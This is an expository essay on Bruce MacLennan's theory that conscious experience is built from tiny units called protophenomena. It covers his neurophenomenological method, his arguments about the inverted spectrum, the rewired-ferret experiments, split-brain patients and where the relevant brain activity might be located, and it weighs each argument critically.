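# Bruce MacLennan's theory of protophenomena as the elements of consciousness

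## What problem does the theory address, and how does MacLennan propose to study experience?

The theory of protophenomena holds that conscious experience consists of an enormous number of elementary units, called protophenomena, each tied to a small site of activity in the brain. A single protophenomenon is normally too small to notice. Bruce MacLennan, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, proposed the theory in the 1990s.

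The theory addresses what the philosopher David Chalmers, in a 1995 article, named the hard problem of consciousness: how and why subjective experience accompanies physical processes in the brain. Other problems about consciousness are difficult too, but neuroscientists know roughly what a solution would look like. They can hope to explain how a brain combines sight with memory, or how somebody crossing ice switches from automatic walking to deliberate steps, by describing the neural processing involved. They can do this without describing what any of it feels like. Chalmers wrote that people widely agree experience has a physical basis, but "we have no good explanation of why and how it ...". MacLennan's 1996 paper was one of 26 commentaries on the article. He had already proposed his main idea, an elementary unit of consciousness as a way of connecting the subjective with the objective,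 in *The investigation of consciousness through phenomenology and neuroscience* (1995). MacLennan's *Consciousness* (2007) describes the method more fully.

### Why experience resists ordinary science

Scientists work from particular observations that other people can check, but experience is private, and every observation depends on it. Even an astronomer reading a dial is having an experience, so scientists can't observe experience from outside it. They also try to separate the observer from the thing observed, which they can't do when studying consciousness, because a conscious state includes both the person attending and what they are attending to.

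MacLennan thinks a science of experience is possible. He points out that all observation is ultimately private, even in physics, and that physicists establish public facts because trained people with different theoretical commitments come to agree. He thinks students of consciousness can do the same. He follows the philosopher John Searle in attributing some of the resistance to an ambiguity in the word "subjective", which can mean either first-person or biased. Someone can seek unbiased knowledge of first-person matters without contradiction.

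MacLennan uses warmth to show where the ordinary method fails. Physicists separated the feeling of warmth, which varies from person to person, from temperature, on which trained observers can agree. They then explained temperature as the mean kinetic energy of molecules. This worked because they had first set the feeling aside, which scientists can't do when the feeling is what they want to explain. More generally, MacLennan claims that third-person things (objects, properties, processes) reduce to other third-person things, and that trying to reduce a first-person phenomenon to any of them is a category mistake, an error about what kind of thing it is.

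The example doesn't fully support the claim. It shows only that one famous reduction left a feeling out, and a later science could still account for that feeling. A materialist who identifies felt warmth with a brain process would say that the inner and outer descriptions refer to the same thing, so there is no confusion of categories. In the 2007 paper, MacLennan asserts the claim in one sentence and refers readers to Chalmers, Searle and his own earlier papers for a longer discussion of why the problem is hard. His method doesn't seem to depend on the claim, though, since someone who expects a full reduction one day could still want the map he proposes.

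### Two reductions, side by side

MacLennan proposes to break an experience into smaller parts that are themselves parts of experience, and to break the accompanying brain process into smaller biological and physical processes, as neuroscientists already do. He would then match the parts of the experience with the parts of the brain process. He never explains a feeling as something other than a feeling. As with other reductions, the simpler parts make a complicated thing easier to understand, and MacLennan adds that a good reduction also considers how the whole shapes its parts.

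Neuroscience and the study of experience can guide each other. The brain processes rapid and slow motion differently, so observers should look for a difference in how the two appear. Any subtlety that observers find in the experience of colour implies some neural process, which neuroscientists can then look for.

MacLennan calls this neurophenomenological reduction. It is part of what he calls neurophenomenology, the study of experience by combining trained first-person description with neuroscience. The word dates from 1990 but is better known from the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, who gave it his own meaning in the mid-1990s. Varela offered a research method and stressed that minds are embodied. MacLennan uses the term more loosely, and he uses the method to arrive at a smallest unit of experience, which Varela's programme did not call for.

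An obvious objection to the first-person half of the plan is that people observe everything by means of consciousness, so it is unclear how they could observe consciousness itself. MacLennan answers with an analogy to a camera. A camera cannot photograph its own aperture, the opening that lets light reach the film. But a photographer can learn a good deal about the aperture by varying its size and watching how brightness, focus, diffraction and depth of field change in the pictures. Very simple subjects, such as a point of light or a blank uniform field, expose effects that a busy scene would hide. They also hide other effects, so the photographer needs busy scenes too. For consciousness, the simple subjects are states like concentration on a single point in meditation, or laboratory situations that control what a person is aware of. The busy scenes are everyday and altered states.

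The analogy gives MacLennan an answer to the claim that consciousness is unobservable in principle, but it is a weaker guide to how well the observing will go. A photographer can also unscrew the lens and look at the aperture to check what the pictures seemed to show, while nobody has a second way to observe consciousness. MacLennan's scheme relies instead on agreement among observers, so it depends heavily on the observers being good.

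MacLennan therefore wants observers trained in phenomenology, the study of the structure of experience that the philosopher Edmund Husserl made into a discipline. One of its techniques is to vary a simple experience systematically to reveal its structure. He dismisses untrained introspection as naive. Husserl's example of someone turning an ordinary die in front of an observer shows the difference. The observer sees a turning cube with spots, and anyone who knows dice sees a die, which may even look like an invitation to gamble. A report of black ellipses changing shape inside white parallelograms might seem accurate, but it comes from a theory about vision. The experience also extends over time, because the observer retains the last moment of the turn (Husserl called this retention) and anticipates the next (protention). The observer expects the die to have a back and a certain weight, and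 would be startled to find it hollow behind or extremely heavy.

This is slightly at odds with the plan to break experience into parts, since Husserl uses his example to warn against dividing experience into tiny patches of colour. MacLennan responds that the parts need not all be patches of colour, because expectations, moods and intentions also have elementary constituents.

MacLennan describes two ways of dividing experience. A qualitative reduction separates it by kind, such as visual from auditory. This can only be approximate, because some neurons in auditory cortex respond to visual stimuli and some in visual cortex respond to sounds, which suggests that seeing is never purely visual. A quantitative reduction divides experience by size, and for this MacLennan drew on the anatomy of the brain. Many brain regions contain topographic maps, in which a neuron's position corresponds to some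 dimension of the stimulus. That dimension is location on the body in the cortex that deals with touch, location on the retina in visual areas, and frequency in auditory cortex. Bats also have maps for the Doppler shift of their echoes. The neurons across such a map do essentially the same job but in different locations. In the primary sensory areas, researchers have linked them to small pieces of the stimulus, such as pressure on one patch of skin.

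Experience seems to divide into parts in a similar way. The visual field has different colours in different places, in hallucinations as well as in ordinary sight. If this division continues down to the smallest units of the neural representation, presumably single neurons, the part of experience that corresponds to each unit is a protophenomenon.

That last step is an extrapolation. Although people can easily check that the left of the visual field differs from the right, no one has confirmed by attending to their experience that the division continues down to the scale of a neuron, and MacLennan accepts that under normal circumstances no one could. The maps he cites are also sensory and motor, so for moods and intentions the parallel is so far a conjecture.

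### The inverted spectrum

MacLennan demonstrates the method in most detail on a puzzle that goes back at least to John Locke in 1690. The puzzle is whether one person could experience red on seeing what everyone else experiences as violet, and so on through the whole spectrum, without anybody ever finding out. Everyone would still call blood red, having learned the word from the same things. If this is possible, two people can match in everything they say and do and still differ in what they experience. MacLennan thinks it looks possible only because people describe their experience carelessly.

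MacLennan begins by supposing that one listener hears as high the frequencies that another hears as low. In ordinary hearing, rising pitch reaches a limit beyond which people can't even imagine a higher one. Falling pitch gradually turns into rhythm, and eventually into a loudness that comes and goes. According to MacLennan, people hear pitch above about 100 Hz, rhythm below about 10 Hz, and a mixture in between. Because only low pitch shades into rhythm, a listener with the whole range inverted would hear beats at high frequencies and could say so. If only the pitched part were inverted, the listener would hear a falling tone climb to its highest note and then break abruptly into beats.

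The brain has a corresponding asymmetry. It represents higher frequencies by their place on a map in auditory cortex, but at about 5 Hz and below, nerve impulses synchronize with the sound wave. These figures agree only loosely with the ones for experience, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because any listener who tries the experiment can hear the difference between the two ends of the scale.

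Colour is more difficult, though MacLennan easily rules out an exchange of light and dark because darkness, unlike light, has no varieties. As Francis Bacon put it, "All colors will agree in the dark".

Hue forms a circle in experience. People picture it as a line from red to violet, which makes inversion look like a simple reversal. MacLennan attributes this picture to Newton's discovery of the spectrum, which led people to apply the single dimension of wavelength to what they see. The circle has two axes, one from yellow to blue and one from red to green, an arrangement that goes back to the physiologist Ewald Hering in 1878. The ends of the axes are four "unique hues", each of which looks unmixed. Unique green, for instance, has no blue or yellow in it. Adding a third axis from light to dark turns the circle into a sphere. An inversion might then exchange the two ends of an axis, or exchange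 one axis for another.

The properties of yellow rule out several of these swaps. Yellow is intrinsically the brightest hue, while blue is the closest to dark, which writers have recognised since Aristotle. Colour researchers speak of the "yellow anomaly". Somebody who experienced yellow when looking at blue light would report a blue anomaly instead, which would reveal the swap. The same fact rules out exchanging the yellow–blue axis with the red–green one, because red and green have no comparable tie to light and dark.

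The remaining pair, red and green, lie on opposite sides of the circle, each halfway between yellow and blue. To distinguish them, MacLennan uses Goethe's theory of colour, which he considers poor physics and very good phenomenology. Goethe observed that red and green are different kinds of intermediate. Green is a simple mean between yellow and blue and resembles both. Red resembles neither in that way, but an observer can reach it by intensifying yellow and blue (Goethe's word is *Steigerung*), which ends in a pure red "like fine carmine on white porcelain". As further support, MacLennan notes that no single wavelength produces unique red, so it is missing from the spectrum. He also cites the cross-cultural studies of Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, in which languages with only two basic colour words divide warm and bright colours from cool and dark ones, a third word is roughly red, and a fourth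 is green. He concludes that each of the four hues has its own character, and that undetectable colour inversions are impossible.

The argument about pitch is convincing, and so is the one about yellow, provided light and dark are not also swapped. (If they were swapped along with yellow and blue, yellow would still be next to light, so the argument would have to rely on the point about darkness.) The red–green step is much weaker. It depends on Goethe's finding that green looks like a mean of yellow and blue, but Goethe was a painter and would have known that yellow and blue pigments make green. That knowledge could have contaminated his finding, just as MacLennan complains that knowledge of physics contaminated the phenomenology of the spectrum.

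The supporting facts don't help much either. The fact that unique red needs a mixture of lights concerns which lights produce which response. Someone whose red and green experiences were exchanged would also need a mixture to see what everybody calls pure red, whatever it looked like to them. In an earlier commentary on the same question, *Neurophenomenological constraints and pushing back the subjectivity barrier* (1999), MacLennan set out to break the remaining symmetries without appealing to basic colour categories and described the arguments from those categories as weak, but eight years later he cited Berlin and Kay on colour words in support.

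MacLennan also notes that colours carry many associations. The ancient Greeks applied *chlôros*, nominally "green", to blood, dew and tears, apparently because the word also meant moist or living. Such associations enrich the description of colour, but it is doubtful that they would expose an inversion, because people learn them from things. Someone born with red and green exchanged would have learned them from the same leaves and blood as everyone else.

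### Different qualities in the same structure

Even if the red–green argument can be repaired and every swap is detectable, people's experiences might still differ in ways that behaviour doesn't reveal. The psychologist Stephen Palmer pressed this possibility in the 1999 article on which MacLennan was commenting. Palmer agreed that literally reversing the rainbow would be detectable, but he thought three other transformations might not be, depending on whether certain colour categories count. His more general point was what he called the isomorphism constraint. Two sets of experiences are isomorphic when they pair off one to one so that every relation within the first set (this is brighter than that, this lies between those two) also holds between the partners in the second. Behavioural tests, he held, can establish the relations among a person's experiences but nothing below that level,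 such as what those experiences are like.

Let $Q$ be the set of one person's colour experiences. An undetectable swap is a reshuffling of $Q$ that preserves all the relations among its members. If MacLennan's asymmetries all hold, the only such reshuffling is the one that leaves every experience where it is. But suppose a second person's colour experiences form a set $Q'$ that shares no members with $Q$ but has all the same relations. The brightest hue in $Q'$ has the same relations to the other hues in $Q'$ as yellow has in $Q$, but it doesn't look like yellow. The asymmetries don't rule out this case, because they are themselves relations, and $Q'$ has all of them. Similarly, a triangle with three unequal sides has no symmetries, but that doesn't determine whether it is drawn in chalk or in ink.

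So the conclusion that undetectable inversions are impossible is true at most of rearrangements of a fixed stock of qualities. MacLennan's answer to the other case comes from his theory of what qualities are. He holds that protophenomena have no qualities of their own and acquire them only through their dependence on one another, so the same structure guarantees the same qualities. Someone who takes Palmer's possibility seriously doubts that structure guarantees this, and the observations about pitch and colour don't give them a reason to accept it.

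Two other commentators on Palmer tried to close the gap in different ways. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argued that two sets of experiences that differ in quality but share all their relations are not logically possible, because nobody can coherently specify them. MacLennan needs this kind of argument, since it would extend his result about swaps to quality in general. But Harrison has to show that the description of $Q'$ contains a contradiction, and its lack of detail is not enough to make it incoherent.

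*The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) defends functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. It replies that Palmer's imagined "color machine" greatly underestimates how complex a system would have to be to match human colour experience. It also argues that once we appreciate how actively the brain produces experience, there is no room for a passive inner observer to whom the colours could look different. A richer structure does make it less likely that some quite different set of qualities would fit it, but doesn't rule this out. A reader who isn't already a functionalist can accept all the neuroscience and still wonder about $Q'$.

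Palmer thought the most promising approach was to change one person's brain with a biological intervention and have that person compare their experience before and after. MacLennan's trained observers would be well suited to such experiments. The experiments would reveal changes in the quality of one person's experience, though the intervention might also alter their memory of the earlier experience. Objective knowledge of what another person's experience is like still seemed unattainable to Palmer.

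## What is a protophenomenon, and how do many of them make an experience?

MacLennan defines protophenomena as the elementary constituents of phenomena. A phenomenon is anything that appears in consciousness, such as a perception, a fear or a plan. Each protophenomenon has an intensity, which is the degree to which it is present in consciousness, and an activity site, which is the physical structure whose activity corresponds to that intensity. A rough example of an intensity is the felt pressure on one small patch of skin. The simplest hypothesis is that an intensity is a single non-negative number.

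In his 1995 paper, MacLennan tied each protophenomenon to a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The protophenomenon's intensity corresponded to the electrochemical activity at the synapse, and the causal links between protophenomena corresponded to networks of dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals. The paper's keywords include another name for the protophenomenon, "phenomeniscon", which does not appear in the 2007 paper. By 1996 MacLennan was using the more neutral term "activity site", and in 2007 he said that nobody could yet identify these sites and that synapses were only one of several candidates.

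MacLennan's account of how a protophenomenon relates to the brain also became more definite. The 1995 abstract describes the problem as how brain processes *cause* awareness. In 2007 he calls a protophenomenon and its activity site "two mutually irreducible aspects of a single underlying reality", which makes him a double-aspect monist. On this view, the activity and the intensity are one thing, which a scientist can measure from outside and the subject experiences from inside, so the activity doesn't cause the intensity.

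MacLennan estimates that one person's conscious state might consist of 10 to 100 billion protophenomena, and that a single phenomenon typically consists of millions. The larger estimate seems to assume about one protophenomenon per neuron. A neuron receives signals through thousands of synapses, so if the synapses were the activity sites, as in the 1995 paper, the total would be thousands of times higher.

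### Why the units are not small experiences

Philosophers have sometimes described the simplest pieces of experience as sense data, such as "red-here-now", a patch of colour at one place and time. As a first approximation, MacLennan treats visual experience as made up of similar units, something like pixels, but he thinks the real units are probably more complex. Psychophysical evidence suggests that their brightness profiles are closer to Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. Units that seem visual will also have an auditory aspect, and many other units have nothing to do with the senses. Most units are also active, meaning that the presence of one affects which others are present, much as a neuron both responds to its surroundings and acts on them.

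The largest correction concerns the word "red". Because protophenomena acquire qualities only through their dependence on one another, no single unit is red.

This is one reason why protophenomena are not just very small phenomena. Another is that phenomena are observable by definition, since they appear to someone, while a protophenomenon normally appears only as part of something much larger. Changing one protophenomenon would rarely be noticeable, just as nobody notices one altered pixel in a detailed image or one altered molecule in a chair. MacLennan says that protophenomena have "essential subjectivity" without being experiences themselves, but this phrase does little to explain what subjectivity is when nothing appears to anyone.

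The existence of protophenomena is open to question if people can't observe them. MacLennan suggests treating them for now as theoretical entities, which scientists postulate to help explain things and keep as long as they are fruitful. He compares them to atoms in the nineteenth century, when physicists could disagree about whether atoms were real and still use atomic theory. The comparison shows that postulating something unobserved can be reasonable, but atomic theory had already explained measurements, such as the fixed proportions in which elements combine. The 2007 paper has no comparable result for protophenomena.

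Protophenomena might instead be emergent properties of large or complex brains. MacLennan compares them to sound, which physicists describe by assigning a pressure to every point in a volume of air. Strictly this is a fiction, because air consists of separate molecules and one or two molecules have no pressure, but the pressure distribution in a room is still objective. Similarly, protophenomena might make sense only for a large mass of neurons, with no critical number at which they suddenly appear. This would weaken the comparison with atoms, because an atom exists whether or not it is part of a chair, while pressure at a point is defined in terms of the surrounding gas. If protophenomena are like pressure, they are useful for describing an experience in fine detail, but it is harder to say that an experience is built from them.

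### How the units depend on one another

In MacLennan's theory, billions of protophenomena form an experience only because their intensities depend on one another. The intensity of each is regularly related to the recent intensities of thousands of others, or even hundreds of thousands, and MacLennan calls these relations protophenomenal dependencies. Each intensity also depends on extrinsic variables, which are influences from outside the experience, chiefly sensory input. In principle, differential equations can describe these dependencies, and MacLennan developed the mathematics for synapses in the appendix to a 1996 technical report.

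A system of only two units is enough to show the idea. (The example is an illustration and not MacLennan's own.) Let $x$ and $y$ be the two intensities, $x'$ and $y'$ their rates of change, and $u$ an extrinsic variable:

$$x' = -x + 0.5y + u, \qquad y' = -y + 0.5x.$$

Each intensity fades when left alone, and each raises the other at half strength. Only $x$ receives input from outside. If the input stays at $u = 1$, the system settles where $x = 0.5y + 1$ and $y = 0.5x$, so $x = 4/3$ and $y = 2/3$. Without the links, it would settle at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The links therefore strengthen $x$ and make $y$ present even though no input reaches it directly.

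The links also make the two intensities vary together. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

$$(x+y)' = -0.5(x+y) + u, \qquad (x-y)' = -1.5(x-y) + u.$$

Once the input stops, the difference between the intensities fades three times as fast as their sum. With the links cut, sum and difference fade at the same rate. This is a miniature version of what MacLennan means by coherence. He holds that a phenomenon is nothing more than the coherent activity of masses of protophenomena, and compares it to a chair, which is one object because its atoms are bound together and move together. (Whether coherence is enough to make one experience out of many units is the combination problem, which critics have pressed.)

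Outside influences can change $u$, as a flash of light does, or change the dependencies, represented here by the two 0.5s, as alcohol or illness does. A stroke or Alzheimer's disease can change the dependencies permanently. Learning changes them too. MacLennan suggests that it can couple a group of protophenomena more tightly, until they vary coherently and something previously unnoticed becomes a phenomenon. This might happen when a listener learns to pick out the viola in a string quartet.

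Because of these outside influences, nobody could predict the course of an experience from the experience alone. The physical description is presumably complete, so a critic could say that the phenomenal world has no effects and that the theory is unnecessary. MacLennan replies that a purely physical theory omits experience and so leaves a large body of evidence unexplained. That is a good reason to want a theory of experience, but it doesn't show that experience has any effects. His double-aspect monism gives him a better answer, since if an intensity and the activity at its site are the same thing, the intensity has all the effects of the activity.

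### Quality from relations alone

MacLennan still has to explain why some protophenomena contribute to seeing red and others to hearing middle C. Neurons in visual cortex are not essentially different from neurons in auditory cortex, and a neuron responds to an edge or a line because of the pattern of its connections. From this, MacLennan infers that the dependencies between protophenomena likewise determine what each one contributes to experience. He calls this "essentially a structuralist theory of qualia".

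In the two-unit example, suppose $u$ is zero. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ then leaves the equations unchanged, so the two units have the same role. If quality comes only from dependencies, they can't differ in quality, however much their activity sites differ. A brain has billions of unequal connections and is unlikely to contain many symmetries like this, so it can have a great variety of roles and therefore of qualities.

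The account is most persuasive about where experiences are felt. People feel a pain in a finger or a toe, never in the part of the cortex where the corresponding activity occurs. MacLennan explains this with the brain's topographic maps. Nearby neurons in a map are more likely to be connected, and their interactions define which points are neighbours, regardless of where the neurons are. This system of neighbourhoods is the space in which a person feels the pain. He also cites referred pain as evidence, since someone can feel pain in a part of the body that is distant from its source but adjacent to it in the cortex, perhaps because the cortex has remapped itself after the loss of a limb. The remapping explanation is now disputed. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) reviewed the classic remapping studies, including those on amputation, and concluded that the cortex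 strengthens existing connections and does not give its areas new functions.

It is harder to see how relations could account for red. Relations can determine that one colour lies between two others, but as the case of two structurally identical sets of colours showed, someone can accept every such relation and still ask why red looks the way it does. MacLennan can't derive an answer from his equations, because similar equations might describe quantities that nobody feels. He asserts that the quantities in his equations are felt. He calls intensity "a sort of fundamental quale", which means that he takes bare felt presence as given and tries to explain only its variety. This is a smaller and more plausible task than explaining experience from nothing.

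He also leaves open whether protophenomena associated with different neurotransmitters have different kinds of intensity, each with its own way of being present in consciousness. If so, protophenomena would have something very like qualities, and the relations among them would not account for everything.

Structural accounts of experience have attracted more attention since then. Kleiner, in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, points to recent activity in virtually every field that studies consciousness. But the hypothesis that quality is structural gives little support to protophenomena in particular, because people can accept it without accepting tiny units. Integrated information theory, for example, identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in a physical system. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a paper on the theory, describes an experience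 as "not a collection of phenomenal atoms but a structured whole". Its parts are contents that a person can distinguish, such as a hand and a book, together with relations such as the hand's being on the book. MacLennan agrees that relations determine quality, but he places them among parts far too small for anyone to distinguish.

### The rewired ferrets

MacLennan cites experiments by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues as evidence that connections determine quality. They operated on newborn ferrets to remove the usual input to the auditory thalamus, the relay that feeds auditory cortex. Fibres from the retina then grew into the relay, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eye.

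Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, imaged the rewired auditory cortex of four ferrets while the animals viewed stripes at different angles, and compared it with the visual cortex of three normal ferrets. In normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same angle lie together in patches, and the patches meet around points called pinwheel centres. The rewired cortex had the same kind of arrangement, and its cells were as selective for angle as those in visual cortex. But its patches were larger, and it had about a quarter as many pinwheel centres for its area (1.1 per square millimetre, against 4.5). Its long-range internal connections were more regular than those in normal auditory cortex but less regular than those in visual cortex.

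A second experiment tested how ferrets would respond to light that reached the auditory cortex. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), they trained the ferrets to go left for a light processed by the normal hemisphere and right for a sound. When they then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left. Makin and Krakauer report that further surgery confirmed the ferrets were using the rewired pathway. Destroying the normal visual relay in the thalamus had no significant effect on performance, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex severely impaired the response to light and left the response to sound intact. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though with lower acuity than normal vision.

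MacLennan infers from these results that the ferrets were having visual experiences in their auditory cortex. Sur was more cautious, telling MIT News that the animals "behaviorally interpret" the input as visual. His caution seems right, because the ferrets had only two responses available. A ferret would go left if the rerouted light looked like ordinary light, but also if it produced an unfamiliar experience more like seeing than hearing, or if it produced no experience and the signal just reached the circuits that control turning left.

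MacLennan's own theory, in which connections determine quality, arguably predicts that a cortex with partly visual and partly auditory connections should give rise to an experience somewhat different from normal sight. The two-way choice couldn't have detected this difference.

The researchers changed both the internal connections and the source of the signals, so the experiment also can't separate their effects. Someone who thinks that an experience is visual because it comes from the eye would have made the same prediction as MacLennan. Makin and Krakauer add that detecting a light doesn't require the new sensitivity to angle, so the behaviour is no evidence that the auditory cortex acquired a new function. The result with finer and coarser stripes goes beyond simple detection, but it doesn't test sensitivity to angle either. Makin and Krakauer also quote the original researchers' suggestion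 that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the input. This helps MacLennan in one respect, since he also believes that visual and auditory neurons are much alike. But if the local operations are alike too, the difference between seeing and hearing has to come from the input or from connections with the rest of the brain. The experiments do make it unlikely that auditory tissue produces auditory experience whatever signals it receives, but MacLennan draws a stronger conclusion than that.

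### Unity as a matter of degree

For MacLennan, a person's phenomenal world, the whole of their actual and possible experience, is the totality of their protophenomena. The unity of consciousness consists in the dense network of dependencies among protophenomena, with no separate subject holding them together. Cutting enough of this network should therefore divide one consciousness into two.

MacLennan applies his theory to split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the two hemispheres. As he reads the evidence, the operation leaves two subjects in one head, each unaware of the other. He would expect this because the cut removes connections between activity sites, and hence dependencies between protophenomena. He also supposes that the division is gradual, with the two halves becoming less dependent on each other as the surgeon cuts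 more fibres, though he says he doesn't know whether there is experimental evidence for this.

The two-unit example shows what a gradual division would look like. We can replace the 0.5 in both equations with a link strength $k$ between 0 and 1. With steady input to $x$, $y$ settles at $k$ times $x$. The influence of one unit on the other therefore shrinks smoothly as $k$ falls, and the system doesn't suddenly become two at any value above zero.

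Split-brain surgery leaves the brainstem intact, so MacLennan describes the patient as having two loosely coupled phenomenal worlds. The hemispheres can also signal to each other outside the brain, for instance when one twitches the skin of the face and the other feels it, apparently without either being aware of the exchange. MacLennan thinks this differs only in degree from two people interacting, and he places the unity of consciousness on a continuum from an intact brain, through split-brain patients, to separate people.

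This continuum of unity is hard to reconcile with MacLennan's own definitions. A twitch of the cheek reaches the other hemisphere as a sensation, and a friend's remark reaches a listener as a sound. Both are sensory input, which the theory treats as an extrinsic variable rather than a dependency among protophenomena. If dependencies that pass through the outside world also count towards unity, it is unclear what remains extrinsic. If they don't count, two people in conversation are not on the continuum, and MacLennan needs a way to tell where one phenomenal world ends.

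The split-brain patients are also weaker evidence than he suggests. A critic could say that each patient is one subject whose hemispheres no longer share information, which would fit the same failures to report or act. MacLennan's theory doesn't rule this out, because it has no rule for how weak the links must be before there are two subjects. Even if the strength of the links varies smoothly, the number of subjects may not, since it is hard to make sense of one and a half subjects.

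### The unconscious mind

MacLennan supposes, for simplicity, that every neuron has activity sites and therefore protophenomena. This seems to leave no room for an unconscious mind. He takes his description of the unconscious from the psychologist Carl Jung, who included in it forgotten memories, unnoticed perceptions and things people do without attending to them. MacLennan offers three explanations for the unconscious and regards them as compatible.

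One possibility is that some protophenomena are active but incoherent. People feel air molecules as wind when the molecules move together, but don't notice them when they move at random. Similarly, incoherent protophenomena would form an unnoticed background noise. This seems plausible for stray activity, but much unconscious activity is highly organised. Walking requires millions of neurons to act in close coordination, and people usually do it without noticing how. If coherence were enough to make a phenomenon, people should be vividly aware of the details of walking.

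MacLennan could also explain walking by extending what he says about split-brain patients. A normal brain might contain several loosely coupled phenomenal worlds, each conscious in itself and unconscious only from the point of view of the others. The world that includes the protophenomena of speech and movement can make itself known, so people identify it with the self. The effects of the others would appear in it as hunches, moods or compulsions. MacLennan points out that split-brain patients also seemed perfectly normal until laboratory tests revealed anomalies. But those patients had undergone an operation that cut a known set of connections. MacLennan doesn't say how, in a brain without such a cut, to tell a second consciousness from a well-organised process that isn't conscious at all.

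The remaining explanation is that protophenomena don't accompany everything a neuron does. If the activity sites are in the dendrites and not in the axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from the cell body, then the pattern of axons could shape experience without being part of it. MacLennan connects this with Jung's archetypes, inherited patterns that have no content until something activates them. This could account for unconscious *form*, such as an innate readiness to perceive or act in certain ways. It doesn't obviously account for the unnoticed perceptions on Jung's list, because processing an unnoticed sound presumably involves dendrites as much as processing a noticed one.

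These three explanations also make the theory difficult to test, because MacLennan can attribute an unreported brain process to noise, to a second consciousness or to the axons. An unconscious process cannot count against his assumption that every neuron has protophenomena unless he says in advance which explanation applies to which process.

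## Which physical systems could have protophenomena, and could a robot be conscious?

Because nobody can yet identify the activity sites, the theory leaves open who or what else could be conscious. If protophenomena depend on a property that only living neurons have, no silicon machine has them. If they depend on something as general as information processing, they could be almost everywhere.

### Where the activity sites might be

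MacLennan's working hypothesis places the sites in the dendrites. Signals in dendrites are graded, meaning that they vary in strength, whereas the impulses that travel down an axon are all-or-nothing. The neuroscientist Karl Pribram argued that consciousness goes with the graded activity and not with the impulses, following the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who said that "the more reflex the reflex, the less does mind accompany it". On this view the sites would be synapses. The intensity of a protophenomenon might correspond to the flow of neurotransmitter (the chemical that carries a signal across the synapse), to the number of receptors it has bound, or to the voltage across the membrane on either side of the gap.

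The cell body is a closely related candidate, since its membrane voltage is also graded and could serve as the intensity.

Norman Cook prefers the axon hillock, the place where the axon leaves the cell body and impulses begin. When a neuron fires, several hundred thousand ion channels open there, briefly connecting the fluid inside the cell with the fluid outside. Cook takes this opening to be the single-cell basis of subjectivity, and he holds that feeling is stronger when more neurons fire in synchrony. He assigns cognition to the dendrites, where Pribram locates experience. One difficulty is that heart muscle cells also open their ion channels when they fire, and they fire in close synchrony, but few people would attribute feelings to a heart.

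Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett, among others, have linked consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, which MacLennan describes as a more controversial suggestion. McFadden proposes that firing neurons generate the field, which in turn influences their firing, and that the brain needs this feedback to process information. He also proposes that the experiences people can report are associated with the part of the field that affects motor neurons. If only the first proposal is right, the field adds to the dependencies among protophenomena and makes those dependencies more diffuse than the brain's wiring would suggest. If the second is right too, some of the activity sites may be in the field itself.

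MacLennan thinks experiments should decide among these candidates, but the results would be harder to interpret than he suggests, because the candidates rise and fall together in a working brain. Activity at the synapses changes the voltage of the cell body, which makes the neuron fire, which changes the field. If an experience grew stronger with one of these quantities, it would usually grow stronger with the others too.

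An experimenter might use a drug to stop neurons from firing while their dendrites stayed active, to see whether experience continued. But people need firing neurons to report anything, so if the reports stopped, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the experience had stopped too. Blocking a single small region would leave the person able to speak, but it would also cut that region off from the rest of the brain, so its protophenomena might continue without the speaker knowing.

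### How many units each candidate gives

If the sites are cell bodies or axon hillocks, a human brain has one per neuron, or roughly 86 billion (about 16 billion of them in the cortex), which fits MacLennan's estimate of 10 to 100 billion. If they are synapses, it has hundreds of trillions. The field would give far fewer, and MacLennan calculates the number using the logon, a unit of information that the physicist Dennis Gabor introduced in 1946.

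Gabor started from the fact that a very short sound has no definite pitch, because it takes several cycles of a wave to establish a frequency. He proved that, beyond a certain limit, a signal can be located more precisely in time only by locating it less precisely in frequency. A signal of limited length and frequency range therefore has only a finite number of independent components, each called a logon. The same trade-off holds in space, between where a pattern is and how finely it alternates. A logon of the brain's field would therefore be a blurred patch of stripes, like the Gabor wavelets that may describe the units of vision.

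For a sheet of cortex with area $A$ and a field that can vary over distances no smaller than $\delta$, the number of logons is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{A}{\delta^2}.$$

MacLennan uses a cortical area of 2,200 cm². McFadden puts the resolution of the field at less than 1 mm. A resolution of 1 mm (0.1 cm) gives $2{,}200/0.01 = 220{,}000$ logons, and 0.1 mm gives 22 million. The exact figures depend on how resolution is measured, but MacLennan is confident of the order of magnitude.

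These numbers are too small for the rest of the theory. MacLennan assigns millions of units to a single phenomenon. At 1 mm, the whole field would have only about as many units as a 470 by 470 image has pixels, and they would have to make up everything a person sees, hears, feels and thinks at one moment. At 0.1 mm, the field could hold perhaps a handful of phenomena. MacLennan points out that sites in the field wouldn't rule out further sites in neurons, and he would probably need those as well.

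The field is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an intensity is a single non-negative number, because each logon has both an amplitude and a phase (the position of its stripes within the patch). MacLennan asks how the two could affect experience differently. Gabor's method also allows many ways of dividing the same field. The patches can be broad with a precise stripe width or narrow with an imprecise one, and the total is the same. So the calculation measures how much the field can vary, but it doesn't identify one set of patches as the real units.

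### Other animals

In 1995, MacLennan listed the nature of nonhuman consciousness among the problems for his method. In his theory, a phenomenal world with fewer activity sites has fewer ways to vary, so he expects animals with simpler nervous systems to have simpler experience. Whales and elephants have larger brains than people, and he accepts that their phenomenal worlds probably have more ways to vary than ours. He adds that phenomenal worlds can differ radically in structure as well as in their number of units.

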